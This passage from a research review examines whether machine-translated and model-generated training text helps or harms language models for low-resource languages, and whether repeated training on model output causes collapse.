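Zhu and colleagues then tested the models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Two contain school science questions, one easier and one harder, and a third asks for the best ending to a short description. The fourth, XCOPA, asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of an event. For example, a model has to decide whether a shadow fell on the grass because the sun was rising or because someone had cut the grass. Zhu and colleagues treat XCOPA as a proxy for fluency. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the six languages for each kind of training text. It includes a fourth kind, SynRank,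 which the next part explains.

| Training text | Harder science | Easier science | Endings | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 23.82 | 34.78 | 32.04 | 58.13 |
| Web text cleaned by handwritten rules | 24.54 | 35.32 | 32.76 | 58.33 |
| Web text selected by SynRank | 24.56 | 35.31 | 32.12 | 58.07 |
| Translated Cosmopedia | 26.01 | 35.98 | 32.47 | 55.93 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

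Translated text gave the best average on both sets of science questions and the worst on XCOPA. Zhu and colleagues conclude that translated text adds knowledge about the world but reduces fluency.

The table differs from the paper in one place. The paper prints an XCOPA average of 59.67 for the cleaned web text, but the six scores in that row average 58.33. With the printed figure, cleaning seems to raise XCOPA by 1.5 points, but the real gain is 0.2 points.

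Both halves of the conclusion rest on small differences. On the harder science questions, the models trained on web text did slightly worse than guessing, and translated text raised their scores to one point above it. The easier questions are more informative, but more than half the average gain there comes from Chinese, and Zhu and colleagues describe the Chinese web text as extremely poor. XCOPA has only 500 questions, so chance alone can move one language's score by about two points. Vietnamese fell by 7.8 points, more than half the total drop, while Chinese rose by 3.4.

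Swahili had by far the least web text of the six languages, and its scores changed little. Translated text lowered its XCOPA score by 0.2 points and raised the other three by 0.1 to 1.5 points.

Translation also may not have caused the drop in XCOPA scores. Zhu and colleagues trained English models on the original, untranslated Cosmopedia, and these scored 62.0 on the English version of the test, compared with 67.7 for models trained on raw English web text. This drop is larger than the average drop in the six languages. Because of its subject matter and style, Cosmopedia may contain fewer of the everyday situations that the test covers.

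XCOPA doesn't involve writing, so a model could do badly on it and still write natural Thai. The paper reports no ratings by native speakers and no search for translationese in the models' output. Its evidence that translated pretraining text harms fluency is therefore weak. The harm is still plausible, because next-word training teaches a model to reproduce the style of its training text.

### Using synthetic text to select human text

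SynRank, the second method in the paper, avoids the problem by using the translations only to select which web pages to keep, never to train the language model.

It relies on a small, fast classifier that judges a document by its words and short phrases. Zhu and colleagues gave the classifier 10,000 translated Cosmopedia documents as good examples and 10,000 raw web documents as bad ones. To keep it from favouring Cosmopedia's style too strongly, they scored a set of web pages, added the best ones to the good examples and trained it again. They then scored the whole web collection and kept the highest-ranked documents. For a fair comparison, they kept the same share of each language as the handwritten rules had.

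SynRank matched the handwritten rules on both sets of science questions and barely changed XCOPA scores. In Vietnamese, scores rose further as the filter became stricter, up to keeping only the top 20% of documents. Unlike handwritten rules, SynRank doesn't require people who know the language, only a translation system and an ordinary computer.

The classifier distinguished translated Cosmopedia from web text with more than 99% accuracy in the four languages the paper lists. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the translated text is cleaner, but the classifier could also be detecting the style of machine translation. In that case it would favour the machine-translated web pages that Thompson and colleagues found in large numbers, and the selected "human" text would contain a smaller share of human writing than the raw collection. The paper doesn't report how much of the selected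 text people wrote.

### Mixing translated and human text

Most developers would combine the two kinds of text, but Zhu and colleagues never did. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from the chip company NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, tests such mixtures on a much larger scale. It describes a collection of 2.8 trillion tokens translated from English into 22 Indian languages.

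For the 12 larger languages, Google's Gemma 4 31B translated whole documents so that it could use the context around each paragraph. The same model then compared every translation with the original and scored it from 0 to 100. It rewrote translations that scored below 75, and the pipeline discarded any that still scored below 75.

The team tested Indian-language text by adding it late in the pretraining of an NVIDIA model. Each run used 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. They first tried existing public collections and scored the model on MILU, a test built from Indian examination questions. The model scored 47.1 before this training. Human text from the web and PDF files raised its score to about 62, an older collection of translated Wikipedia articles to 60.8, and a mixture of both to 63.3.

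Translated text alone was only slightly worse than human text, and combining the two worked best. Adding the new translations to human web text raised scores above those from a mixture of the public collections, by 1.3 points on MILU, 3.4 on translated science questions and 8.0 on translated mathematics problems.

The large gain in mathematics and the small one on Indian examinations suggest that the model learned mostly what the English documents contained. About 40% of the English source material consists of questions and answers that a model generated from web pages, and much of the rest is mathematics, code and instructions. Another possibility, which NVIDIA and AI4Bharat raise, is that training in Indian languages helped the model use mathematics it had already learned in English. Their experiments can't tell which explanation is right.

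They also ran each configuration only once. They tested only knowledge and reasoning, so it is unknown whether a model trained on the mixture writes better or worse Tamil than one trained on human text alone. Three of their four tests are translations from English, which may favour a model trained on a lot of translated text.

Converting the translations into another script produced a much larger effect. Gemma rewrote some of the Malayalam text in Latin letters. A model trained on Malayalam in its own script scored 30.1 on mathematics problems in Latin-script Malayalam, while one trained with the Latin-script text scored 73.1. The two training recipes differed in other ways too, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole 43-point gap.

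None of the training tests covered the ten smaller languages, which include Bodo and Santali. The collection nevertheless contains 18.7 billion tokens of translated Bodo, almost certainly far more than Bodo speakers have published online. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat have not yet established how well the automatic quality scores in these ten languages agree with native speakers' judgments. If the translations have consistent faults, those faults will appear in the training data of a model that uses them far more often than Bodo written by people.

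### Repeating scarce human text

A developer could avoid machine-written text by showing the model the same human text several times. Many multilingual training runs already do this through temperature sampling, which gives small languages a larger share of training than their share of the data. If nᵢ is the amount of text in language i, its share of training is proportional to

nᵢ^(1/τ)

A higher τ makes the shares more equal. If one language has a thousandth as much text as another, setting τ to 3.3 gives it about an eighth as much training instead of a thousandth. Each of its sentences then appears about 120 times as often as a sentence in the larger language.

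Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, compared this setting with natural proportions in models of 3 billion parameters. They kept the total at 100 billion tokens, 40% of it English, and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. As they added languages, the models trained on natural proportions predicted text in the more common languages about equally well, while temperature sampling raised the average loss in those languages by up to about 0.1.

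Part of that rise occurs because a larger share for small languages leaves less for the others. When Foroutan and colleagues held the existing languages' data constant, the rise was smaller. They attribute the rest to noise, since very small languages tend to have poor web text and oversampling repeats it. For example, a model would learn little from repeated exposure to the duplicate and bot-written Wikipedia articles that Tatariya and colleagues found.

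The experiment doesn't show what the small languages gained from their larger share, and it didn't include synthetic text. Two other results come closer to a direct comparison. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues trained models on Wolof, a West African language. The raw web collection has only about 93 million distinct Wolof tokens, so a run of 500 million tokens must have repeated the text about five times. That model scored 22.6% on a general-knowledge test, the same as one trained on 500 million tokens of translated text. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the appendix can't show which approach is better. It also limited translated text to 500 million tokens, although the main advantage of translation is that a developer can produce far more.

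The Punjabi experiment from NVIDIA and AI4Bharat is more informative. One model's 45 billion Indian-language training tokens were all Punjabi web text. The web collection holds only about 118 billion tokens across all its languages, so this model was probably trained on the same pages repeatedly. With a pool of 10 billion translated tokens added, the score rose from 66.7 to 78.2 in mathematics and from 59.1 to 63.1 on MILU. Tripling the pool added another 1.6 points in mathematics and 2.7 on MILU. New translated text therefore seems to help knowledge and reasoning more than another pass over the same human text. However, the mixtures also differed in other ways, and again nobody tested fluency.

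### Choosing a teacher model

Instruction tuning needs far less text than pretraining, so developers can have a strong model write all of it. Most pick the largest one available. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) tested whether that is a good rule by having ten teacher models write training examples in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. They trained 240 student models in all. In the main experiment, each teacher wrote three sets of 10,500 examples per language, and every student started from the same base model, OLMo 3 7B.

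Their Polyglot Score combines the quality of a teacher's text with the performance of its students. For quality, they averaged four measures:

- how much the requests differ from one another
- how much the answers differ from one another
- how easily the base model predicts the answers, which stands in for fluency
- the mark that an AI judge gives each answer, from 1 to 5

For performance, they tested the students on cultural and factual knowledge, mathematics and judging which of two chat answers is better. They expressed each result as a share of the improvement that a reference model had made over the same base:

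(student − base) / (reference − base)

If the base scores 40 and the reference 60, a student that scores 55 has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Miranda and colleagues add the quality and performance figures and express the sum in standard deviations, so a higher score means a better teacher. The table gives the average over six languages and the results for German and Arabic.

| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | Average | German | Arabic |
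|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 0.726 | 1.655 | 0.145 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 | 0.706 | 1.468 | −0.058 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 0.595 | 1.756 | −0.464 |
| Command A | 104 | 0.546 | 1.673 | −1.360 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 0.469 | 1.644 | −0.488 |
| GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed | 0.461 | 1.766 | −1.117 |
| Granite 4.0 | 3 | 0.312 | 1.000 | −0.072 |
| Granite Micro | 0.4 | 0.304 | 1.102 | −0.282 |
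| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.140 | 1.195 | −0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −0.356 | 0.891 | −1.693 |

Llama 3.1 70B finished ninth, behind a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Miranda and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how well it taught across the nine models of known size, but nine are too few to rule one out. Within each family, the larger model always had the higher average, so the larger of two Gemma models is still the better choice. Llama's poor result probably has more to do with language coverage, since it officially supports eight languages, compared with more than 100 for Gemma.

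Small differences in the ranking mean little because the performance measure can be unstable. When the reference model barely improves on the base, the formula divides by a number close to zero. In Arabic, nine of the ten teachers had negative average scores, which suggests that their students ended up worse than before training. The exception was Granite 4.0, whose Arabic answers were among the worst by the study's own quality measures.

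Teachers' average score in a language also rose with that language's share of Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across the six languages. Six languages are too few to establish a trend, but the direction supports the critics' argument that teachers are weakest in the languages where developers most need them.

None of the six languages is very low-resource. Miranda and colleagues give Indonesian the lowest rating, "medium". Arabic has the smallest share of Common Crawl, at 0.65%, which is still thousands of times the share that Burkert and colleagues estimate for Fijian. For truly low-resource languages, Miranda and colleagues recommend combining synthetic data with text collected from people.

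### Three ways for a teacher to write examples

The teachers in this study produced examples in three ways, which the paper calls Generate, Translate and Respond. In Generate, the teacher uses a few existing examples to write a new request and answer. In Translate, it translates an English request and answers it in the target language. In Respond, it answers a request that already exists in the target language.

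With Gemma 3 27B as the teacher, Generate worked best in German and Respond in Arabic, while Generate and Translate were almost equal in Indonesian. Miranda and colleagues suggest that Generate works well in German because the teacher starts from better examples. They recommend Translate and Respond for languages with fewer resources, but the results vary too much between teachers to support a firm rule. With Aya Expanse as the teacher, Respond did far worse than Translate in Arabic, but the reverse was true in Indonesian.

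In a further comparison, having Gemma translate the requests and answer them gave an average score of 1.36 in Arabic, German and Indonesian. When a small version of NLLB translated the requests and Gemma still wrote the answers, the score was 0.80, no better than the 0.85 for having NLLB translate both requests and answers. Stilted requests seem to lead even a good teacher model to write worse training examples, so fixing only the answers would not solve the problem.

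### The Tagalog test

Miranda and colleagues then applied their recommendations to Tagalog, which was not in the main study. They trained a small Gemma student on 10,000 examples from each source and evaluated it on FilBench, a benchmark for Philippine languages.

| Training examples | FilBench score |
|---|---|
| Public Tagalog data | 47.24 |
| Written by GPT-4o mini | 47.67 |
| Written by Gemma 3 27B | 49.52 |
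| Written by Gemma 3 27B, 25,000 examples | 49.73 |

Synthetic examples from GPT-4o mini were barely better than the public data, some of which was machine-translated. Using a better teacher, Gemma, added almost two points, while more examples added little. Gemma may have helped partly because the student came from the same model family. In the main study, students also tended to learn well from a related teacher if it was competent.

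One of the researchers, a native speaker, also rated 50 examples from each of three teacher models without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemma scored 4.10 for fluency, GPT-4o mini 2.80 and Aya Expanse 2.48. For cultural accuracy, which covers correct references to Filipino places and customs, Gemma scored 4.22, GPT-4o mini 2.74 and Aya Expanse 3.32.

Aya Expanse scored higher than GPT-4o mini as a teacher on the Polyglot Score, and switching to it slightly improved the student model's test results, but its Tagalog was less natural. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training text can improve a model's task performance while being a worse example of the language. Only one person judged how natural the text was, and nobody rated the student models' fluency.

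### Grounding examples in each language's Wikipedia

A teacher can also start from text that people have written in the language. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft project that did this for 13 Indian languages. The resulting dataset, also called Updesh, has 9.5 million examples in two parts.

The larger part covers reasoning, such as mathematics problems and puzzles, which the researchers consider much the same in every culture. Llama 3.1 405B translated these from English. For the smaller part, Qwen3 235B generated questions and answers, stories, dialogues, summaries and translations based on Wikipedia passages in the target language. Some passages came from articles about Indian festivals, food, architecture and religious practice.

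The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 on this data and compared the data with three existing datasets that contain a lot of translated material. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice tests and average chrF on translation and summarisation tests, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training data | Llama: multiple choice | Llama: writing | Phi-4: multiple choice | Phi-4: writing |
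|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.33 | 8.91 | 53.17 | 34.20 |
| Bactrian-X | 45.37 | 23.81 | 49.25 | 24.45 |
| IndicAlign | 42.14 | 15.67 | 51.71 | 13.77 |
| Aya Collection | 42.73 | 9.69 | 54.41 | 13.93 |
| Updesh | 42.89 | 36.41 | 56.61 | 36.56 |

Updesh had the best results for writing by a wide margin, and the three older datasets all made Phi-4 worse at it. On multiple-choice questions, Llama did better with Bactrian-X than with Updesh. Phi-4 also scored lower on some individual tests after training on Updesh. Its score fell from 68.3 to 60.1 on trivia questions and from 33.3 to 27.8 on translating conversations from English.

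An earlier summary by Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, *The role of synthetic data in Multilingual, Multi-cultural AI systems*, reports that low- and medium-resource languages gained most, which narrowed their gap with larger ones. The detailed results for Phi-4 partly support this. In the writing tests, Odia rose from 27.4 to 33.6, but Hindi fell from 46.3 to 40.4. The gap between them shrank by about 12 points, and Hindi's decline accounted for nearly half of that reduction.

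Languages outside the dataset benefited if they were close to one inside it. Llama's score for Awadhi, a close relative of Hindi, rose from 15.9 to 33.7. Its score for Santali, which belongs to a different language family and has its own script, rose only from 2.8 to 4.6.

Chitale and colleagues also trained on each part separately and concluded that grounded generation is better than plain translation. Training on only the translated reasoning examples lowered Phi-4's average writing score from 28.6 to 1.8, while training on only the Wikipedia-based part raised it to 32.0. But the Wikipedia part includes practice in translating and summarising, which the writing tests measure, and the reasoning part includes neither. A fair test would have used the same tasks in both parts and changed only the source of the text.

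Native speakers of Assamese, Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam and Punjabi rated 2,000 of the Wikipedia-based examples on qualities such as fluency and accuracy. Of about 10,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, only 27 were zero, and most were 2. These ratings are reassuring about gross errors, particularly in Assamese, where the model had often translated into Bengali instead and filters had to remove the results. But a three-point scale can't distinguish adequate writing from good writing, and according to the earlier summary, people found room for improvement. As in the Tagalog test, the raters read the training examples, not the trained models' output.

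### Cultural content in translated text

A perfect translation of an American article into Odia is still about America. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat make this point about tests, citing a study in which models' scores changed when mathematics problems were given settings suited to different regions, even though the mathematics stayed the same. Their own training collection has the same limitation, since every document in it started in English. Zhu and colleagues likewise warn that translated pretraining text may carry Western norms.

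Updesh was an attempt to avoid this, and Chitale and colleagues tested it with 4,399 questions from Indian communities about health, education, money and the law. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers from seven versions of Phi-4, each trained on different data, and the researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings. A version trained on the full Updesh dataset with shorter examples came first, at 1,696. The IndicAlign version followed at 1,659, well ahead of those trained on Bactrian-X, at 1,311, and the Aya Collection, at 1,208. IndicAlign also includes conversations based on Wikipedia articles about India, so both leading datasets contain material about the country.

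The ratings for the separate parts of Updesh make that explanation less certain. The model trained on translated reasoning examples was rated 1,537, above the 1,483 for the model trained on Wikipedia-based examples, although the Wikipedia-based model won a larger share of its comparisons. People asked the questions, but only GPT-4o judged the answers, and Chitale and colleagues found GPT-4o unreliable on finer cultural points.

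Another approach is to prompt the model for local content directly. One prompt in *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generated pretraining text in Indian languages, instructs the model to write as a particular Indian person, without translating, and to base all its advice on practical Indian realities. Such a prompt can draw out what the model has already learned about life in India, but it can't supply new information as a Wikipedia article can.

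Chitale and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia may document urban practices better than the customs of rural and minority communities, so text based on it could repeat that imbalance. The method also needs a Wikipedia edition with enough sound articles. The Hindi and Tamil editions have enough, but the Greenlandic edition did not, even before it closed.

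## Whether losses build up when models train on model output repeatedly

Most experiments so far train a model on synthetic text only once, so they would miss small losses that add up over generations of models. The critics' case depends on this buildup, which researchers have tested mostly in English and in simple mathematical models.

### How a rare word disappears

The best-known definition of model collapse comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). In this process, each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tail of the data distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less than that data.

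The main cause is sampling. Take a word that makes up one in every 10,000 words of a language. The chance that a sample of N words misses it completely is

(1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

A word that appears once in every 10,000 words on average has about a 0.7% chance of being missing from a random sample of 50,000 words and about a 61% chance of being missing from a sample of 5,000. A model that learns the language only from a sample without the word can't write it, so no later sample will contain it.

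A word that survives the first round can still disappear later. It appears an average of five times in a sample of 50,000 words, but by chance it may appear only twice. The next model then learns its frequency as 1 in 25,000, and the risk of losing it in the following sample rises to about 14%. The table shows the chance that the word has disappeared if each generation perfectly copies word frequencies from a fresh sample of the previous generation's output.

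| Generations | Samples of 50,000 words | Samples of 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 5 | 21% | 86% |
| 10 | 42% | 92% |

When samples are small, most of the damage happens in the first round, but with larger samples it builds up so slowly that a test of a single round would miss nearly all of it.

Real models don't copy frequencies this exactly. Shumailov and colleagues name two other sources of error. The model may be unable to represent the whole distribution, or training may fail to find the best fit. Either can speed up the loss or slow it down. A model that builds words from parts can write a Turkish verb form that was missing from its sample if it has learned the stem and the endings. But developers often generate text with settings that favour likely words, which removes rare ones faster than chance would.

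### Replacing the old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using a collection of English Wikipedia articles. They trained the model on the articles and had it write a continuation for every 64-token block, which gave them a synthetic collection of the same size. They then trained each later model on the synthetic collection written by the one before it.

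Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose, meaning that later models predicted human writing less well. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round, performance declined only slightly. Later models also produced more text to which the first model would have given a very high probability, and more text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about English church towers, a model one generation later mentioned a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

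Some of the narrowing may come from how the models generated text. The researchers used beam search, which favours probable wording, so rare wording would be scarce in the output even if the models had learned it.

The larger objection is that each generation threw away its predecessor's data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with letting the data accumulate, so that each model trains on the original data plus everything generated since. They worked out the error for linear regression with d numbers to estimate, T examples per round and random noise with variance σ². If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is

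σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulates, the error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ σ²d / (T − d − 1) × π²/6

With replacement, the tenth model has ten times the squared error of the first, while with accumulation it has about 1.55 times, and no later model can exceed about 1.64 times. Accumulation limits the error because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the pool, so its noise shifts the estimate by 1/n as much as the first batch's did and adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error.

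This works only if the original data stays in the pool. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered replacing all the data each round with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The error then rises more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of n, but never stops rising. *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis by Ott (2025), strengthens these results by proving that collapse is practically certain in such models unless the data is kept or grows fast enough.

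Language models behaved as the formulas predict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained four small models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with model output in each round raised the loss in every case, while adding the output to the existing data kept the loss level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this test was also synthetic.

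Results for images were less reassuring. When the researchers generated faces, the error still rose as data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. Later models still varied major features such as gender but seemed to stop producing minor ones such as glasses. A model's average error can therefore stay low while rare features disappear. In a language, those features might be dialect words or unusual verb forms.

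Accumulation also does not repair errors, since in the formula no later model has a smaller error than the first. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise proves that a round of retraining improves an estimate only if it includes fresh real data.

### How much harm a small synthetic share can do

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is much more pessimistic about mixing real and synthetic data. In the models it analyses, collapse persists unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight helps only if it removes almost all their influence. Collapse is worse in larger models when the synthetic data differs significantly from the real data.

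Swahili agreement shows how even a small share of model output can matter. Suppose that 1% of the examples of "a new book" come from a model that always writes the incorrect *kitabu mpya*. If the pool grows tenfold and that share stays the same, a model trained on it still learns to write *mpya* 1% of the time. More data reduces random error but not this error, which eventually makes up all the error that remains.

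This is consistent with the results on accumulation because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing from one generation to the next. *Strong Model Collapse* defines it as synthetic data stopping additional data from reducing the error as it otherwise would. An error that settles at a fixed level counts as collapse only under the second definition.

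*Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixed pool of real and synthetic data with an equally large pool of real data, which low-resource languages do not have. A developer with 10 million words of human Hausa and 90 million synthetic ones can't choose 100 million human words instead. The realistic alternative is to train on the 10 million words alone, and the mixed pool may well be better than that.

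*A Tale of Tails* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, links this to rare forms. It models synthetic data as text with its tail of rare forms cut off, and finds that extra data then brings smaller gains. Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that enough real data can prevent the problem, but no amount of purely synthetic data can restore the original rate of improvement.

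### Eight definitions of collapse

The disagreement over mixed data, like many others, depends on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers for *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. For example, one team found that an image generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off, and called this collapse because the error had risen at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

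Even the OPT-125m result counts as collapse only under some of the definitions. It qualifies because later models produced text unlike anything in the original data. In an earlier version of that experiment, perplexity rose, fell back a little and settled between about 12.5% and 50% above the first model's level. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is not runaway error and doesn't show that the tail disappeared.

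They also ask which set-ups resemble how companies train their largest models. Many of the alarming results assume that synthetic text replaces real text, but the real text on the internet remains available after a model is trained. They expect real and synthetic text to accumulate together while datasets grow and filtering improves. The table groups their forecasts for those conditions.

| Meaning of "collapse" | Forecast |
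|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically or without limit | It will not happen |
| Rare data and distinct categories disappear | It will happen, but how much and how fast is unclear |
| Additional data helps less than it used to | It may happen |

Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so their support for accumulation is not fully independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has connected other kinds of collapse, such as the loss of rare data, to the way data builds up over time. This gap in the evidence matters for small languages. The proofs for accumulation cover average error and do not establish that rare forms survive.

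The conditions they call realistic are those of large companies working mainly with well-resourced languages. The amount of human-written English text keeps growing, while the Greenlandic Wikipedia attracted almost no Greenlandic writers. Replacing old data is also more plausible outside pretraining. For example, a developer might have each new Khmer model rewrite the whole instruction-tuning set and then discard the old set, which is the setup in the pessimistic experiments.

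### One round of synthetic pretraining

The best evidence on pretraining at a realistic scale covers a single round of training on model output. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens of English to check whether the warnings about small shares of synthetic data hold outside simple tests. In one such test, which they attribute to *Strong Model Collapse*, 1% synthetic data was enough to cause collapse in a version of GPT-2 trained on children's stories.

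The researchers compared two kinds of synthetic text, both written by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For rephrased text, the model rewrote real web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers. For textbook-style text, it wrote new chapters on topics suggested by keywords from the web.

Rephrased text caused no degradation when the researchers mixed it with ordinary web text. In the larger training runs, models trained on a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, so the gain came from combining them. For clear-prose rewrites, the best share of the mixture was consistently about 30%.

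Textbook-style text did worse. Training on it alone gave notably higher loss than training on web text, especially in small training runs, and a mixture with two-thirds textbook text also did worse than web text. Kang and colleagues interpret this as the pattern that collapse theory predicts. But with one-third textbook text, loss fell below that of plain web text after about 20 billion tokens.

A likely reason for the difference is that a rephrased page keeps the facts and subject matter of the original web page, while the textbook model started with only keywords. This fits the argument that training needs information from outside the model. That need also limits how far the good result applies to small languages, because developers can rephrase only what people have already written, and repeatedly rewriting the same few thousand Fijian pages would add little new content.

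Both kinds of synthetic text contained a slightly narrower range of words than the web. Words that were common in the test material but rare or absent in some training sets, such as the Danish *hvor* ("where") and the Turkish *dön* ("turn"), raised the loss. These are stray foreign words in tests meant to be English, but they show how cleaned or generated text can drop the scraps of other languages found in raw web pages.

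Kang and colleagues never trained a second generation of models on the output of the first, so their results can't show whether small losses build up. The results are still good evidence against the claim that any synthetic text ruins a model.

### Fast collapse from reused random numbers

In some experiments, models ended up repeating the same phrases within ten generations, far sooner than the theory of gradual error suggests. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found one cause in the software that generates the text. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and a setting called the seed determines those numbers. In vLLM, a program for running language models, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every text in it the same random numbers. Reusing that seed repeats the numbers in the next generation.

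If every text uses the same random seed, the resulting random numbers may make a particular phrase likely near the start of a text. The phrase then appears in many unrelated texts, training makes the model more likely to write it, and the same random numbers make it likely again in the next round. In one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three generations. With a separate seed for each text, the share stayed above 99%.

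Seven models from five families collapsed quickly with the reused seed and kept their variety without it. Liu and Han also found signs of the same fault in the published data of a peer-reviewed study of model collapse. A reused seed cannot explain the OPT-125m results, because they were generated with beam search, which doesn't choose words at random.

Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models in the main tests drifted slowly under repeated training, and the other three became incoherent within three generations. The word sequences from those three remained highly varied, so counting distinct phrases would have missed the worst failures. Anyone who uses such counts to measure a language's range of variation could miss similar failures.

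In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters also declined slowly when trained on its own output, predicting real Wikipedia text less well in each of five generations. The paper's own generation method stopped the decline and produced a mix of predictable and surprising text closer to that of human writing.

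### Ten generations in English, German and Turkish

Average error and phrase counts don't show which parts of a language are lost first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, approached that question using research on how languages change as they pass from one learner to the next. In laboratory studies, each participant learns a small artificial language from the previous participant's output. The language becomes more regular and easier to learn, but it loses useful distinctions unless participants also have to communicate with it.

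Guo and colleagues ran ten generations with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, starting from 50,000 text passages. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, so losses could pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

They compared keeping every output passage, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that scored best on three tasks. A larger Llama model scored each passage by checking whether it could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

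Without filtering, English constructions disappeared in a clear order. The table shows the average last generation in which each type kept more than half its original variety, with example sentences for illustration.

| Type of construction | Example | Last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse | "No," said Mary. | 3.1 |
| Emphasis and topic | It was Mary who called. | 4.2 |
| Passives, comparatives and similar forms | The book was read. | 6.1 |
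| Basic sentence patterns | Mary read the book. | 8.7 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that models are better at grammatical patterns than at using language for a purpose, such as stressing a point. Rarity also explains much of the order in which constructions disappeared, since a construction's frequency correlated strongly with how long it survived (0.73). After ten generations, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

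Word forms became more regular in all three languages. By the third generation, the English models were writing "wringed" for "wrung". Some such forms reflect ordinary language change, like the German *backte* ("baked"), which speakers now use more than the older *buk*. But by the tenth generation, the models' text was far more regular than the human text used for comparison. The table shows results for Llama 2. Systematicity measures how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures.

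| Measure | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, task-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forms, English | 62% | 87% | 71% |
| Regular forms, German | 48% | 70% | 55% |
| Regular forms, Turkish | 71% | 91% | 79% |
| Distinct words in use, English | 28,412 | 14,209 | 22,847 |
| Systematicity, English | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Task-based filtering preserved most of the vocabulary and more than half of the irregularity that would otherwise have disappeared. It also kept sentence structure systematic, whereas without a filter systematicity rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell. A random filter had almost no effect, so the benefit came from which passages the researchers kept rather than from training on fewer passages. A second evaluator from a different model family gave nearly the same result for systematicity.

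Even so, the filter only slowed the losses. About a fifth of the words in use disappeared, and the verbs still became more regular. A filter that selects for clear content gives no particular advantage to "wrung" over "wringed", since both are easy to understand. The same would apply to a dialect form that means the same as the standard one.

The German and Turkish results are narrower than the English ones because Guo and colleagues measured only word forms in those languages. They also do not state where the German and Turkish starting text came from. Both languages have far more text online than Hausa or Khmer. The experiment replaced all the training text each round, which Schaeffer and colleagues consider unrealistic, so it is better evidence of the order in which losses occur than of their likely speed.

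*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) also reports that repeated training changes some parts of a language more than others. In GPT-2 and other small models, surface markers multiplied while deeper sentence structure declined. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* offers a more hopeful theoretical prediction, that successive learners can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset. But its model is much simpler than a language model, and a stable dataset could still lack the exceptions and variants that the first generation had.

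### What repeated training could mean for a small language

Jarvis and colleagues argue that synthetic text will overwhelm small languages first. As an illustration of how that might happen, not a forecast, suppose one language starts with 50 million words of human text and another with 10 billion. Each gains 100 million synthetic words in each of five rounds, while nobody adds human text.

| | Smaller language | Larger language |
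|---|---|---|
| Human words | 50 million | 10 billion |
| Synthetic words after five rounds | 500 million | 500 million |
| Human share of the pool | 9% | 95% |
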